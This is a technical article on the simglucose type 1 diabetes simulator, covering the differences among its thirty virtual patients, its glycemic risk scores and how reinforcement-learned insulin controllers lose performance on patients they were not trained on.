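# Differences between virtual patients and the generalization of reinforcement-learned insulin controllers in simglucose

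## The simulator, its thirty patients and how a controller is trained

Simglucose is an open-source simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body cannot regulate its own blood glucose. Researchers use it to train and test controllers, which are programs that choose insulin doses. Many of these controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. Xie (2018), in *A Type-1 Diabetes simulator implemented in Python for Reinforcement Learning purpose*, describes the software as a Python implementation of the 2008 version of the UVA/Padova simulator, a model from the universities of Virginia and Padova. Simglucose includes thirty virtual patients: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. Each patient is a fixed set of physiological parameters with a name such as adult#001, and the ten patients in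 each age group form a cohort.

A controller trained on one virtual patient usually does worse on the others. The same insulin dose lowers glucose more in some patients than in others, and the controller receives no direct measurement of that difference. Researchers have tried remedies ranging from a separate controller for each patient to a single controller that adapts while it runs.

### Type 1 diabetes and the artificial pancreas

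Insulin is the hormone that lets tissues take up glucose from the blood and limits the liver's glucose production. People with type 1 diabetes produce far too little of it, so they take it every day in two forms. Basal insulin is a slow background supply for the hours between meals. A bolus is a larger dose taken all at once, usually to cover the carbohydrate in a meal.

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) is a sensor under the skin that reports glucose every few minutes, and an insulin pump delivers insulin under the skin. An artificial pancreas, or closed loop, connects the two with a control algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes commercial systems that are hybrids, in which the algorithm adjusts the basal rate but the person still has to announce meals. Fox and colleagues wanted a controller that would need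 no announcements, which is a harder problem.

High glucose (hyperglycemia) causes chronic complications. Low glucose (hypoglycemia) can end in coma or death, and it can come on quickly after a large insulin dose without food. Patek, Breton and colleagues note that a level 40 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) below a nominal 110 is a significant risk, while a level 40 above it would cause no major concern. Insulin also cannot be removed once it has been delivered, which *A closed-loop artificial pancreas based on risk management* (2011) treats as a fundamental difficulty of insulin-only control. A controller that has given too little insulin can give more five minutes later, but one that has given too much can only stop the pump and wait.

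### From a meal and a dose to a glucose reading

The simulator tracks thirteen state variables, which are quantities that change over time. *Model Predictive Control of Type 1 Diabetes* (Magni, Raimondo and colleagues, 2007) lists them and the differential equations that connect them.

| Where | State variables | What they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Stomach and intestine | Qsto1, Qsto2, Qgut | Solid food, liquid food, glucose in the gut |
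| Blood and tissues | Gp, Gt | Glucose in plasma and fast-exchanging tissue; glucose in slow-exchanging tissue |
| Under the skin | S1, S2 | Two chemical forms of the insulin that the pump has delivered |
| Plasma and liver | Ip, Il | Insulin in each |
| Delayed insulin action | I1, Id, X | Signals through which insulin acts on the liver (I1, Id) and on other tissues (X) |
| Under the skin | GM | Glucose at the place where the sensor measures it |

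A meal enters as an amount of carbohydrate. It passes from the solid to the liquid compartment of the stomach, then into the gut at a rate that depends on how much the stomach holds, and from there into the blood. Pump insulin moves through its two stages under the skin, reaches the plasma, and only then starts to build up the delayed signals that lower glucose. The two paths meet in the equations for glucose:

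dGp/dt = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k1·Gp + k2·Gt

dGt/dt = −Uid + k1·Gp − k2·Gt

Here Ra is glucose arriving from the meal, EGP is the liver's production, Uii is the constant uptake by the brain and red blood cells, and E is loss through the kidneys, which begins only above a threshold. The k terms exchange glucose between plasma and tissue. Insulin enters in two places:

EGP = kp1 − kp2·Gp − kp3·Id

Uid = (Vm0 + Vmx·X)·Gt / (Km + Gt)

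Insulin reduces glucose production by the liver and increases glucose uptake by the tissues. The sizes of these effects depend on the parameters kp3 and Vmx, respectively. All thirty virtual patients share the same equations and differ only in the values of such parameters.

The sensor then adds its own errors, so the controller receives a glucose reading that is late and slightly wrong. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) models these errors as a random calibration error, the lag between glucose in the blood and glucose under the skin, and noise that carries over from one reading to the next.

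This model leaves out two of the things that counter low glucose in real life. The 2008 version has no glucagon, the hormone that prompts the liver to release glucose. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues added it in the 2013 version, described in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (2014). A real person would also eat something sweet when their glucose dropped, but the virtual patients in Fox and colleagues' experiments never do. A dosing error may therefore look worse in simulation than it would be at home.

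### What the US regulator accepted

In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the original simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of control strategies for the artificial pancreas. That April, Kovatchev and colleagues report, the agency allowed a clinical trial of a closed-loop algorithm to go ahead solely on the basis of simulated tests. They caution that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in people, and that simulation is a prerequisite for clinical trials, not a replacement for them.

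Dalla Man and colleagues, some of whom built the original simulator, add that the acceptance covers "a single meal scenario only". One can simulate several meals in a row, but the patient's parameters stay constant from meal to meal, and the researchers say the results would not be realistic. Reinforcement learning experiments use such multi-meal simulations. Fox and colleagues, for example, tested each controller on ten-day runs with a random schedule of meals.

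The FDA's decision concerned software that ran in MATLAB with 300 simulated subjects. Simglucose is Xie's independent reimplementation in Python, with thirty subjects. It appeared a decade after the decision and is offered "for research purpose only". Papers that use simglucose tend to call it FDA-approved, as Fox and colleagues do. That description refers to the origin of the equations and is not evidence that the FDA has examined the Python code.

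### Two scores for glucose control

Time in range (TIR) is the share of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It is easy to read, but *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Treatment Adjustment to Exercise in Type 1 Diabetes* points out that it does not distinguish time below the range from time above it. A controller with 75% TIR might leave its patient's glucose too high or dangerously low for the other quarter of the day.

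Glycemic risk scores each reading by how dangerous it is. The version most relevant here goes back to Magni and colleagues, who use the form 10·(g·((ln b)^a − c))², where b is glucose in mg/dL and ln is the natural logarithm. They fix the three constants by requiring a risk of 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL, and equal risks at 50 and 400. They do not print the constants. Emerson, Guy and McConville (2023), in *Offline reinforcement learning for safer blood glucose control*, do:

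risk(b) = 10·(3.5506·((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932))²

For a reading of 70, ln b is 4.248, and raising that to the power 0.8353 gives 3.348. Subtracting 3.7932 leaves −0.445, and multiplying by 3.5506 gives −1.581. The square of that is 2.50, and ten times the square is 25.0. The same calculation at other readings shows that the formula meets all the 2007 conditions.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | 50 | 70 | 100 | 139 | 180 | 280 | 400 |
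|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 56.3 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 25.0 | 56.3 |

Fox and colleagues misprint the risk formula as 10·(3.35506·(ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)², with an extra digit in the first constant and a misplaced bracket. This version gives about 553 at 70 mg/dL and 1,087 at 280 mg/dL, although the paper reports 25 for both. Its minimum lies near 3 mg/dL, so a controller trained on it would get more reward the lower it pushed glucose towards that level. The median risks in the paper's results run from 3.6 to 8.9, which the printed formula cannot produce at any survivable glucose level. The error is almost certainly in the typesetting, not the experiments. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* also repeats the constant 3.35506, but with different brackets, which gives about 22 at 70 mg/dL.

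The correct formula gives zero risk at 139 mg/dL, well above a healthy fasting level. A reading of 100 has a higher risk score (5.7) than a reading of 190 (5.1), even though TIR counts 100 as in range and 190 as out. Training a controller to minimize risk therefore mildly favors keeping the patient's glucose on the high side. Risk figures from different papers are also not always comparable, because the formulas differ. An older index by Kovatchev has its zero at 112.5 mg/dL, and a later conference paper, *Model Predictive Control of glucose concentration in subjects with type 1 diabetes* (Magni, Raimondo and colleagues, 2008), prints constants that put the zero near 126.

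### One five-minute step of training

Fox and colleagues, for example, train a neural network as their policy, the learned rule that turns recent readings into a dose. Each training step covers five minutes of simulated time.

The network's observation consists of the last four hours of CGM readings and insulin doses at five-minute intervals, 48 of each, and includes no meal information.

From these 96 numbers it computes the centre and width of a bell curve, and the program draws a random value from that curve. The randomness makes the policy try doses it would not otherwise give. A squashing function then maps the value to between −1 and 1. Negative values mean no insulin, so half of the output range gives no dose. The program multiplies positive values by a ceiling calculated from the patient's basal rate, so doses are already scaled to the individual patient before training begins.

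The simulator then delivers the dose, adds any scheduled meal, and solves the thirteen equations forward by five minutes. It returns a new glucose reading and a reward, which is the negative of the Magni risk. The reward is −3.5 at 180 mg/dL and −56.3 at 50 mg/dL. Because every reward is zero or negative, Fox and colleagues also impose a very large penalty on runs that end early at extreme glucose levels.

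Finally, the program updates the policy. It stores each step (observation, dose, reward, next observation) in a memory of up to a million records and trains on random batches of 256. The algorithm, soft actor-critic, uses additional networks called critics to estimate the total future reward that follows a given dose in a given situation. Training moves a critic's estimate towards the reward received plus 0.99 times the estimated value of the next observation. It then changes the policy so that doses with higher estimates become more likely, with a bonus for keeping some randomness.

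The discount factor of 0.99 determines how much the later consequences of a dose count. If a bolus leads to a reading of 50 two hours later, which is 24 steps away, the reward of −56.3 counts as about −44 when the critic values the bolus. A consequence loses half its weight after roughly five and three-quarter hours, which is long enough to attribute a low to the dose that caused it.

Fox and colleagues repeated this for 300 rounds of 20 simulated days each, or more than sixteen years of treatment for one virtual patient. In testing, they used the centre of the curve instead of a random draw.

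Simglucose's default reward is the risk at the previous step minus the risk at the current step. Added up over a run without discounting, these differences cancel, leaving only the first risk minus the last. A run that passes through a severe glucose low and recovers can therefore score as well as one that stayed level. Users can replace the default with their own function, and Fox and colleagues used the risk itself.

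Studies usually compare the trained policy with two older kinds of controller. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control sets the dose as a weighted sum of how far glucose is from its target, the total of that difference over time, and how fast glucose is changing. It reacts only once glucose has moved, so it responds late to meals unless someone announces them. Model-predictive control uses a mathematical model of the patient to forecast glucose under different sequences of future doses, and picks the sequence that scores best on a chosen objective. It gives only the first dose, then plans again at the next reading.

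### What the controller cannot observe

Thirteen numbers describe a virtual patient's condition at any moment, but the controller receives only a noisy version of one of them, a limitation known in control theory as partial observability. A glucose reading of 150 mg/dL could come from a patient who has an empty stomach and a lot of insulin that has yet to act, and so needs no dose, or from one who has just eaten lunch. The four-hour history is meant to help the network distinguish these cases.

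Fox and colleagues measured the effect of the missing information by training an "oracle" that received the true thirteen-number state, which no real device could supply. Its median risk was 3.58, against 6.50 for the policy that had only the history, and its median TIR was 78.8%, against 72.7%. The oracle also had a different network design, which may explain part of the gap, but the true state includes the contents of the stomach, and that information very likely helps.

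Even the oracle did not receive the patient's parameters, the constants such as kp3 and Vmx that determine how strongly insulin acts. It hardly needed them in this experiment, because each policy was trained and tested on the same virtual patient, and training could fit the network's weights to that patient's constants without the network representing them explicitly. That fit is wrong for a different patient. Kovatchev and colleagues gave three simulated subjects the same 75 grams of carbohydrate and the same 5 units of insulin at the same time, and got three different glucose curves.

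## How the virtual patients differ, and what the cohort leaves out

The parameters that matter most for dosing describe body weight, insulin absorption, insulin clearance, insulin sensitivity and the basal rate. They act at different points between the pump and the glucose reading and change the response to a dose in different ways.

### From a unit of insulin to a fall in glucose

The simulator works in amounts per kilogram, so it divides every dose by the patient's weight. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) lists the simglucose patients' weights as 23.7 to 45.5 kg for children, 37.9 to 68.7 kg for adolescents and 63.0 to 111.1 kg for adults. One unit of insulin, about 6,000 picomoles, therefore comes to 253 picomoles per kilogram in the lightest child and 54 in the heaviest adult.

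The simulator also divides the glucose from a meal by body weight. Two patients who differed only in weight would need roughly the same insulin dose for the same meal, because the food would raise glucose more in the lighter patient and the insulin would lower it more. A unit given between meals, with no food to offset it, would lower the lighter patient's glucose further.

Absorption determines when the insulin arrives. With S1 and S2 as the two forms of insulin under the skin, the equations are:

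dS1/dt = dose − (ka1 + kd)·S1

dS2/dt = kd·S1 − ka2·S2

Insulin reaches the plasma at the rate ka1·S1 + ka2·S2. High values of ka1 and ka2 give an early, sharp peak, and low values give a late, flat one. No insulin is lost on the way, so these constants change only the timing of a dose. In a patient who absorbs insulin slowly, glucose climbs higher after a meal, and much of the dose is still acting after the food has been absorbed. A controller that responds to high glucose an hour after the meal may also dose again before the first dose has acted, which clinicians call insulin stacking. Patients also differ in how fast carbohydrate leaves the gut, which affects when glucose from the meal enters the blood.

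Clearance is the removal of insulin from the body, partly by the liver (m30) and partly elsewhere (m4). Plasma insulin Ip and liver insulin Il follow:

dIp/dt = −(m2 + m4)·Ip + m1·Il + insulin arriving from under the skin

dIl/dt = −(m1 + m30)·Il + m2·Ip

Integrating both equations over the whole course of a dose D gives the total exposure of the body to that dose, the area under the curve of Ip:

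exposure = D / (m4 + m2·m30/(m1 + m30))

The absorption constants no longer appear in the expression. A patient with a low m4 or m30 clears insulin slowly, so each unit has a larger total effect and acts for longer.

Sensitivity is how strongly insulin acts once it is present. It depends mainly on kp3 in the liver and Vmx in the tissues. Doubling kp3 doubles the reduction in the liver's glucose production for the same insulin signal, but only until production reaches zero. The effect of Vmx is also limited, because glucose uptake is proportional to Gt/(Km + Gt) and so shrinks as tissue glucose falls.

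The basal rate is a treatment setting, and the patient's other parameters determine the value that holds glucose steady between meals. Simglucose supplies a default rate for each patient. A rate taken from a different patient makes glucose drift slowly in one direction, even if no single dose looks large.

Fasting glucose readings show very little of this. Kwon and colleagues report average fasting levels of about 139 mg/dL for children, 144 for adolescents and 143 for adults, and average fasting insulin concentrations that are just as close. However, the three groups need very different amounts of insulin to keep their glucose at those levels.

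Kwon and colleagues altered the patients before training on them. They reduced the glucose distribution volume to 0.65 of its original value, so the same amount of glucose changes the reading more. They also doubled the rates of carbohydrate absorption, cut Vmx by a fifth, and recomputed Vmx and kp1 to keep fasting levels in balance. Their adult#001 therefore has different parameters from the simglucose patient of the same name, which matters when comparing results between papers.

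### Insulin needs across the thirty patients

Total daily insulin (TDI), the number of units a patient needs in a day, summarizes all of these differences in one number. Fox and colleagues list the simulator's TDI for every patient, and the medians here are calculated from those values.

| Cohort | Ages | Lowest TDI | Median TDI | Highest TDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 7–12 | 16.0 (child#003) | 20.0 | 40.9 (child#005) |
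| Adolescents | 14–19 | 24.1 (adolescent#009) | 36.0 | 63.4 (adolescent#008) |
| Adults | 26–68 | 33.8 (adult#004) | 57.2 | 68.3 (adult#005) |

Median insulin need rises with age group, but age group is a poor predictor of an individual patient's need. Child#005 needs more insulin than adult#004 and more than six of the ten adolescents. Adolescent#009 and adolescent#002 are both 19, but they need 24.1 and 62.0 units respectively. Eight of the ten children need between 16.0 and 21.5 units, while child#007 and child#005 need 36.2 and 40.9. A policy trained on a randomly chosen child will probably have been trained on one of those eight, and the other two would be more like adolescents than like its training patient.

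Differences in weight do not fully explain the differences in TDI between the cohorts. Dividing each cohort's average TDI by its average weight gives about 0.64 units per kilogram for children, 0.85 for adolescents and 0.63 for adults. A rule that scaled doses from children to adolescents by weight alone would give the average adolescent about a quarter too little insulin.

Even TDI does not fully capture a patient's sensitivity to insulin. Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou (2016), in *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine*, point out that one unit can act differently in two patients with the same TDI and body mass index. They tried to capture this difference with transfer entropy, which measures how much a record of insulin doses helps to predict later glucose. Their estimate of sensitivity is proportional to transfer entropy divided by TDI, computed from four days of each patient's data.

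### Two units at 250 mg/dL

The correction factor (CF) is the estimated fall in glucose from one unit. Fox and colleagues calculate it with a clinical rule of thumb:

CF = 1800 / TDI

For child#003 this is 1800/16.02, or about 112 mg/dL per unit. For adult#005 it is 1800/68.32, or about 26. Suppose both have a reading of 250 mg/dL and a controller gives each two units.

| | CF | Predicted fall | Predicted glucose | Glycemic risk |
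|---|---|---|---|---|
| child#003 | 112.35 | 224.7 | about 25 | about 161 |
| adult#005 | 26.35 | 52.7 | about 197 | about 6 |

The risk at 250 mg/dL is 17.6. The dose brings the adult's glucose closer to the target range, though still above it, but lowers the child's to a dangerous level. Small errors in background insulin also affect the child more than the adult. An extra 0.1 units an hour over an eight-hour night adds up to 0.8 units, which is predicted to lower glucose by 90 mg/dL in child#003 and 21 mg/dL in adult#005.

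The rule is only an approximation, and it is a bad one at the extremes. For three units in child#003, it gives a glucose level of −87. In the simulator, glucose falls more slowly as it gets lower, because the tissues take up less and the liver produces more through the term −kp2·Gp. The actual low would probably be above 25. The rule also ignores food still in the stomach and earlier insulin that has yet to act.

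A less obvious weakness appears when the rule is combined with the one for meals. That rule sets the carbohydrate ratio (CR), the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, at 500/TDI. Dividing CF by CR gives the rise in glucose that one gram of carbohydrate should cause, which is 3.6 mg/dL for every patient. But the simulator divides the glucose from a meal by body weight, and the heaviest adult weighs almost five times as much as the lightest child. At least one of the two rules must therefore be far off for many of the patients.

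The CF values only estimate the size of the problem, because they were calculated from TDI and not measured by giving each virtual patient a test dose. Fox and colleagues report that their values differ from those supplied with simglucose and gave better control. Estimates of how far one unit lowers glucose therefore differed even with a known patient and full access to the simulator.

### Why the same readings can call for different doses

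Let θ stand for the full list of one patient's parameters. Each patient then defines a separate decision process. All of these processes share the same possible states s, doses a and reward, but the dynamics depend on the patient:

P(s′ | s, a, θ)

This is the probability of moving to state s′ from state s after dose a, in the body described by θ. The state changes from minute to minute, while θ stays constant throughout the simulation. The policy receives neither as input and chooses a dose from the four-hour history h. A collection of decision processes that differ only in an unseen constant is called a hidden-parameter Markov decision process.

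J(π, θ) is the expected total discounted reward of policy π in patient θ. Training on adult#001 searches for the policy with the highest J(π, θ₁), where θ₁ is adult#001's parameter list. Testing on adult#002 measures J(π, θ₂). Training does not reward a high J(π, θ₂), so good performance on adult#002 depends on how similar the two patients are. Kwon and colleagues found that most of the policies they tested lost about ten percentage points of TIR on unseen patients.

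Xie's software fits this description closely. Given a list of patients, it picks one at random each time the simulation resets, so θ changes only between runs. It also returns the patient's name with every reading. Experimenters could include that name in the policy's input, but it would not help with a patient who was absent from training.

The history contains some evidence about θ, since it records how glucose moved after earlier doses, but unannounced meals can hide this evidence. By the rule, one unit of insulin lowers child#003's glucose by 112 mg/dL. If the child also eats 24 grams of carbohydrate, which by the same rules raises glucose by 86 mg/dL, the net fall is 26 mg/dL. One unit given to adult#005 without food also lowers glucose by 26 mg/dL. If the timing matches too, the two records are identical, and a policy must give both patients the same next dose, although the child is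 four times as sensitive to insulin. A longer record would help to separate them, and some adaptive controllers rely on that.

Suppose a policy cannot tell from the record whether it is treating child#003 or adult#005, and the reading is 250 mg/dL. Under the linear rule, the dose with the lowest risk is about 1.0 unit for the child and 4.2 units for the adult. The single dose with the lowest average risk across the two is a little under 1.1 units, which leaves the adult at about 222 mg/dL. Because risk rises steeply as glucose falls too low, the best dose for patients the policy cannot tell apart depends mostly on the most sensitive of them. This calculation covers a single decision in an idealized body, but it does give a reason to expect that a policy trained on a mixed group will leave its less sensitive patients with high glucose.

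### Scaling doses by the basal rate

Researchers can remove part of the difference before learning starts. Fox and colleagues do this through the dose ceiling by which their program multiplies the policy's positive outputs:

ω = 43.2 × basal rate

where the basal rate is the simulator's default for that patient. At the top of its range the policy can deliver, in one five-minute step, the insulin that the background supply would deliver in 216 minutes. The researchers chose the factor so that this maximum would be roughly a normal meal bolus.

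For two hypothetical patients with basal rates of 0.3 and 1.2 units an hour, the ceilings are about 1.1 and 4.3 units per step, so a network output of 0.5 becomes 0.54 units for the first and 2.16 for the second. If all their insulin needs differed by this factor of four, a single policy could dose both in the right proportion. The scaling cannot correct for differences in absorption speed, or for a patient whose insulin needs at meals are unusually high relative to those between meals.

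To measure the benefit of the scaling, Fox and colleagues removed it for the four patients most prone to dangerous failures: child#006, child#008, adolescent#002 and adult#009. Median risk rose 13%, from 9.92 to 11.23. When they instead removed the negative half of the output range for child#001, the share of ten-day test runs in which glucose fell below 5 mg/dL rose from 0% to 6.6%.

The 13% effect is modest, and it probably understates how much scaling helps when a policy moves to a new patient. Each policy in this experiment was trained and tested on the same patient, so even without scaling the network could learn suitable dose sizes for that patient. It could not do this for a patient it had not trained on. Policies trained from scratch on adolescent#002 also reliably ended up giving no insulin, so the scale of the doses can hardly have mattered for one of the four patients. The researchers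 did not compare policies with and without scaling on unseen patients, which would settle the question.

Scaling doses by the basal rate also affects what it means to test a policy zero-shot, on a patient whose data was not used in training. The policy still receives useful information about that patient, because the basal rate reflects weight, clearance and sensitivity together. In a clinic, this rate would come from the patient's existing treatment.

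### What thirty fixed bodies leave out

The Virginia and Padova groups have revised the 2008 model behind simglucose twice. The 2013 version added glucagon, new rules for setting each virtual patient's pump parameters, and a new statistical method for generating the patients. SmartCGMS, another diabetes simulation package, lists simglucose as the 2013 model with the parameter ξ set to zero, which switches off the liver's response to glucagon. The 2018 version extended the simulation from a single meal to a whole day. Kwon and colleagues use its rule that stomach emptying depends on food left over from earlier meals. They also add the effects of exercise and a daily cycle in the liver's glucose output that peaks in the early morning.

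*A simulator with realistic and challenging scenarios for virtual T1D patients* (2022) argues that the available simulators vary insulin and meal absorption too little to reflect real people. In simglucose, the absorption constants differ between patients, but each patient absorbs every dose in the same way.

Holding θ constant is the largest omission. In real people θ drifts over hours with sleep and exercise, and over months with changes in the body and daily routine. Daskalaki and colleagues simulated the changes over hours on the 30-patient educational version of the UVA/Padova simulator. They lowered insulin sensitivity by 25% between 04:00 and 08:00 every day, and raised it by up to 33% on three evenings a week to represent exercise. On an exercise day, one patient's sensitivity can therefore vary by a factor of almost 1.8. TDI varies by a factor of 2.0 among the ten simglucose adults,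 so to the extent that the two measures are comparable, the variation within one patient is nearly as large as the variation across the adult cohort.

With fixed doses, this variation raised the time spent below 50 mg/dL from 0.31% to 1.04% in adults and from 0.01% to 1.64% in adolescents. Daskalaki and colleagues compared the fixed doses with a reinforcement learning controller that adjusted each patient's basal rate and carbohydrate ratio once a day. Both methods used meal announcements, with carbohydrate counts off by up to 50%.

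| With varying sensitivity | Below 70, fixed doses | Below 70, daily adaptation | Above 180, fixed doses | Above 180, daily adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 3.2% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Adolescents | 4.9% | 1.4% | 12.4% | 20.8% |
| Children | 19.5% | 1.4% | 4.6% | 21.2% |

Adaptation removed most of the low glucose but increased high glucose. This was clearly a good trade for the children, but less clearly for the adolescents, whose TIR was lower with adaptation (77.8%) than with fixed doses (82.7%). A controller that changes its settings once a day cannot follow a dip in sensitivity that lasts four hours. It seems to have found daily settings low enough to be safe at the most sensitive hours, much like the compromise dose for two patients that a policy cannot distinguish.

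In *Long-Term Adaptation of Closed-Loop Glucose Regulation Via Reinforcement Learning Tools*, Serafini, Rosales and Garelli studied slower change, over sixteen simulated weeks in ten UVA/Padova adults. They kept an existing closed-loop controller and used a learned policy to adjust only its limit on insulin on board (insulin delivered but yet to act) once a week. The policy's only inputs were the percentages of time that glucose had spent below 70 and above 180 mg/dL. It could leave the limit unchanged, or raise or lower it by 1 to 5% or by 10%. The reward was −2 if time below 70 exceeded 2.5%, −1 if it did not but time above 180 exceeded 20%, and +10 otherwise.

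The same policy was used for all ten adults, after 7,000 training simulations on each. In the test, Vmx and kp3 randomly rose by 20%, fell by 20% or stayed the same from week to week. The policy was compared with a simple manual rule that lowered the limit by 5% after too much low glucose and raised it by 5% after too much high glucose.

The learned policy eliminated time below 70 in eight of the ten adults, while the manual rule left some in all ten. However, time above 180 rose in nine of the ten, from an average of 9.3% to 14.4%, and adult#03 spent 77% of one simulated week above 180. In adult#07, time below 70 rose from 1.5% under the manual rule to 9.3% under the learned policy, with 2.9% below 54. Largely because of that patient, average time below 70 across all ten adults fell only from 1.9% to 1.5%. These results support a more reserved conclusion than that of Serafini and colleagues,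 who judged the learned policy better for nine adults.

Serafini and colleagues attribute the additional high glucose to the reward, which did not improve with further reductions in time above 180 once it was under 20%. They also suggest that a policy shared between patients may miss something particular to one of them, which would fit the result for adult#07. Each simulated "week" was a single ten-hour run with one meal, so the study tests the response to changed sensitivity more than four months of treatment.

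The cohort also doesn't specify sex or ethnicity, so, as Fox and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can use it to check whether a controller works equally well across such groups. The omission also affects their meal schedule, which sets each patient's daily carbohydrate from an estimate of energy use based on weight, height and age, using the constants from the Harris-Benedict equation for men. Under this schedule, switching patients changes the diet as well as the body.

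Each age group has only ten patients, and researchers sometimes exclude some of them. Daskalaki and colleagues excluded two of the ten children as outliers because their glucose fluctuated too much, and say that other teams have made similar observations. In a larger test on 100 virtual adults, they excluded two whose glucose had fallen below 40 mg/dL on fixed doses when insulin sensitivity varied. They argue that no control algorithm could have rescued those two and that a clinical study would have excluded them as well. They may be right, but a policy trained on another patient is most likely to harm patients like these, and an average over the remaining patients doesn't include that risk.

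## How much control is lost on an unseen patient

Some virtual patients are harder to control than others under any controller. If the loss is measured as the difference between a policy's score on the patient it was trained on and its score on another, part of that difference may therefore have nothing to do with the policy.

### Two measures of the gap

Let π_i be the policy trained on patient i, and let J_j(π) be the performance of a policy π on patient j. Performance can be total reward, as before, or an outcome such as TIR. The raw gap follows one policy from its training patient to another patient:

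J_i(π_i) − J_j(π_i)

Transfer loss keeps the patient fixed and compares that patient's own policy with the borrowed one:

J_j(π_j) − J_j(π_i)

The raw gap equals the transfer loss plus the difference in difficulty between the two patients:

J_i(π_i) − J_j(π_i) = [J_i(π_i) − J_j(π_j)] + [J_j(π_j) − J_j(π_i)]

In a hypothetical example, a policy trained on patient A keeps A's glucose in range 85% of the time, and a researcher then tests it on patients B and C.

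| Invented example | TIR with own policy | TIR with A's policy | Raw gap | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient B | 73% | 71% | 14 points | 2 points |
| Patient C | 90% | 79% | 6 points | 11 points |

The policy transfers worse to C than to B, since C would gain eleven points from a policy of their own and B would gain only two. Transfer looks bad for B and fairly good for C by the raw gap, but that measure doesn't account for B being a difficult patient.

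Virtual patients can differ this much in how hard they are to control. Dei Rossi (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning approaches for Artificial Pancreas control*, trained a separate policy for each of ten adults in the MATLAB version of the UVA/Padova simulator. The method, Sarsa(λ), keeps a table of estimated returns for combinations of glucose level, rate of change, active insulin and dose. After each step, it updates the entries it has recently used.

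| Subject | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR with own policy (%) | 67.6 | 74.4 | 77.8 | 72.8 | 68.4 | 56.2 | 68.3 | 74.2 | 37.2 | 66.6 |

Subject 9 reached 70.4% after Dei Rossi made the available doses milder. Using that figure, if transfer were perfect, every borrowed policy would do exactly as well as the patient's own. Training on subject 3 would still produce an average raw gap of 9.0 points on the other nine adults, while training on subject 6 would produce a gap of −15.0 points, as if the policy had improved on unseen patients.

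Transfer loss also has a weakness, because it depends on how well training went on patient j. When Dei Rossi also trained controllers for the ten adults with tile coding, which shares what it learns between similar situations, subject 4's TIR was 58.3% instead of 72.8%. A policy trained on another patient could easily look better than such a weak one, as happens with adolescent#002 in simglucose. A negative transfer loss therefore usually suggests that training on j failed.

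### Eight algorithms trained on one patient per cohort

Kwon and colleagues measured the raw gap for eight algorithms from safe reinforcement learning. In this branch of the field, a policy has to maximize its reward while it keeps a separate cost below a limit d:

maximize E[Σ γ^t·R] subject to E[Σ γ^t·C] ≤ d

Here R and C are the reward and cost at step t, and γ is the discount factor. In this benchmark the cost mostly reflects glucose outside the target range, and the limit is 100. Some algorithms, such as PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag, multiply the cost by a penalty weight and raise that weight whenever the cost exceeds the limit. CPO instead restricts each policy update to changes it estimates will keep the cost within the limit. In both cases the expected cost is an average over runs with the training patient only, so a policy can fully satisfy the constraint and still be unsafe for a different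 patient.

For each algorithm, the researchers trained nine policies, one for every combination of age group and condition. The conditions were type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 without one. (In type 2 diabetes the body still makes some insulin but responds weakly to it.) Each policy trained on one patient (child#001, adolescent#001 or adult#001) for five million five-minute steps, or about 47 simulated years. The researchers repeated the training with three random seeds, then tested the policies without further training on patients #002 to #010 of the same cohort.

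| Algorithm | TIR, training patient | TIR, unseen patients | Change (points) | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.36% | 77.70% | −11.7 | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.08% | 75.42% | −12.7 | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CPO | 87.28% | 76.73% | −10.6 | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.29% | 75.20% | −10.1 | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| CRPO | 84.94% | 74.50% | −10.4 | 4.12 | 6.14 |
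| RCPO | 82.98% | 74.09% | −8.9 | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.79% | 74.43% | −8.4 | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.74% | 38.75% | +2.0 | 20.34 | 19.97 |

Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 points of TIR, 10.4 on average. Their results on unseen patients all lie within four points of each other, so the choice among those seven mattered much less than the change of patient.

Kwon and colleagues give a TIR above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of the safety constraints. All seven algorithms met both conditions on the training patient, and none met either on the unseen patients. However, these are clinical thresholds, and the comparison leaves out the cost that the algorithms actually had to keep under 100. The risk index is Kovatchev's older version, which gives a reading of 70 mg/dL a score of about 7.8 instead of 25.

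The algorithms that did best on the training patient tended to lose the most control on unseen patients. Overfitting to one patient would produce this pattern, but seven algorithms with three seeds each are weak evidence of overfitting, and the same algorithms still ranked at or near the top on unseen patients.

Ranking algorithms by the gap alone would be misleading, because PCPO would then be the best generalizer in the table. It kept even its own training patient in range only 37% of the time, which Kwon and colleagues rightly call a training failure.

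### What the ten points consist of

The benchmark runs on GlucoSim, the researchers' own simulator, with altered versions of the simglucose patients. The task is also different, because the agent recommends boluses and meals but does not control the pump's basal rate. That rate stays fixed and, for type 1 patients, depends only on body weight. The simulator rejects some recommendations, such as a bolus when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, a bolus within an hour of the previous one, or a ninth bolus in one day, so some dosing errors never reach the patient. The agent can also recommend food when glucose is low, which Fox and colleagues' controllers could not do.

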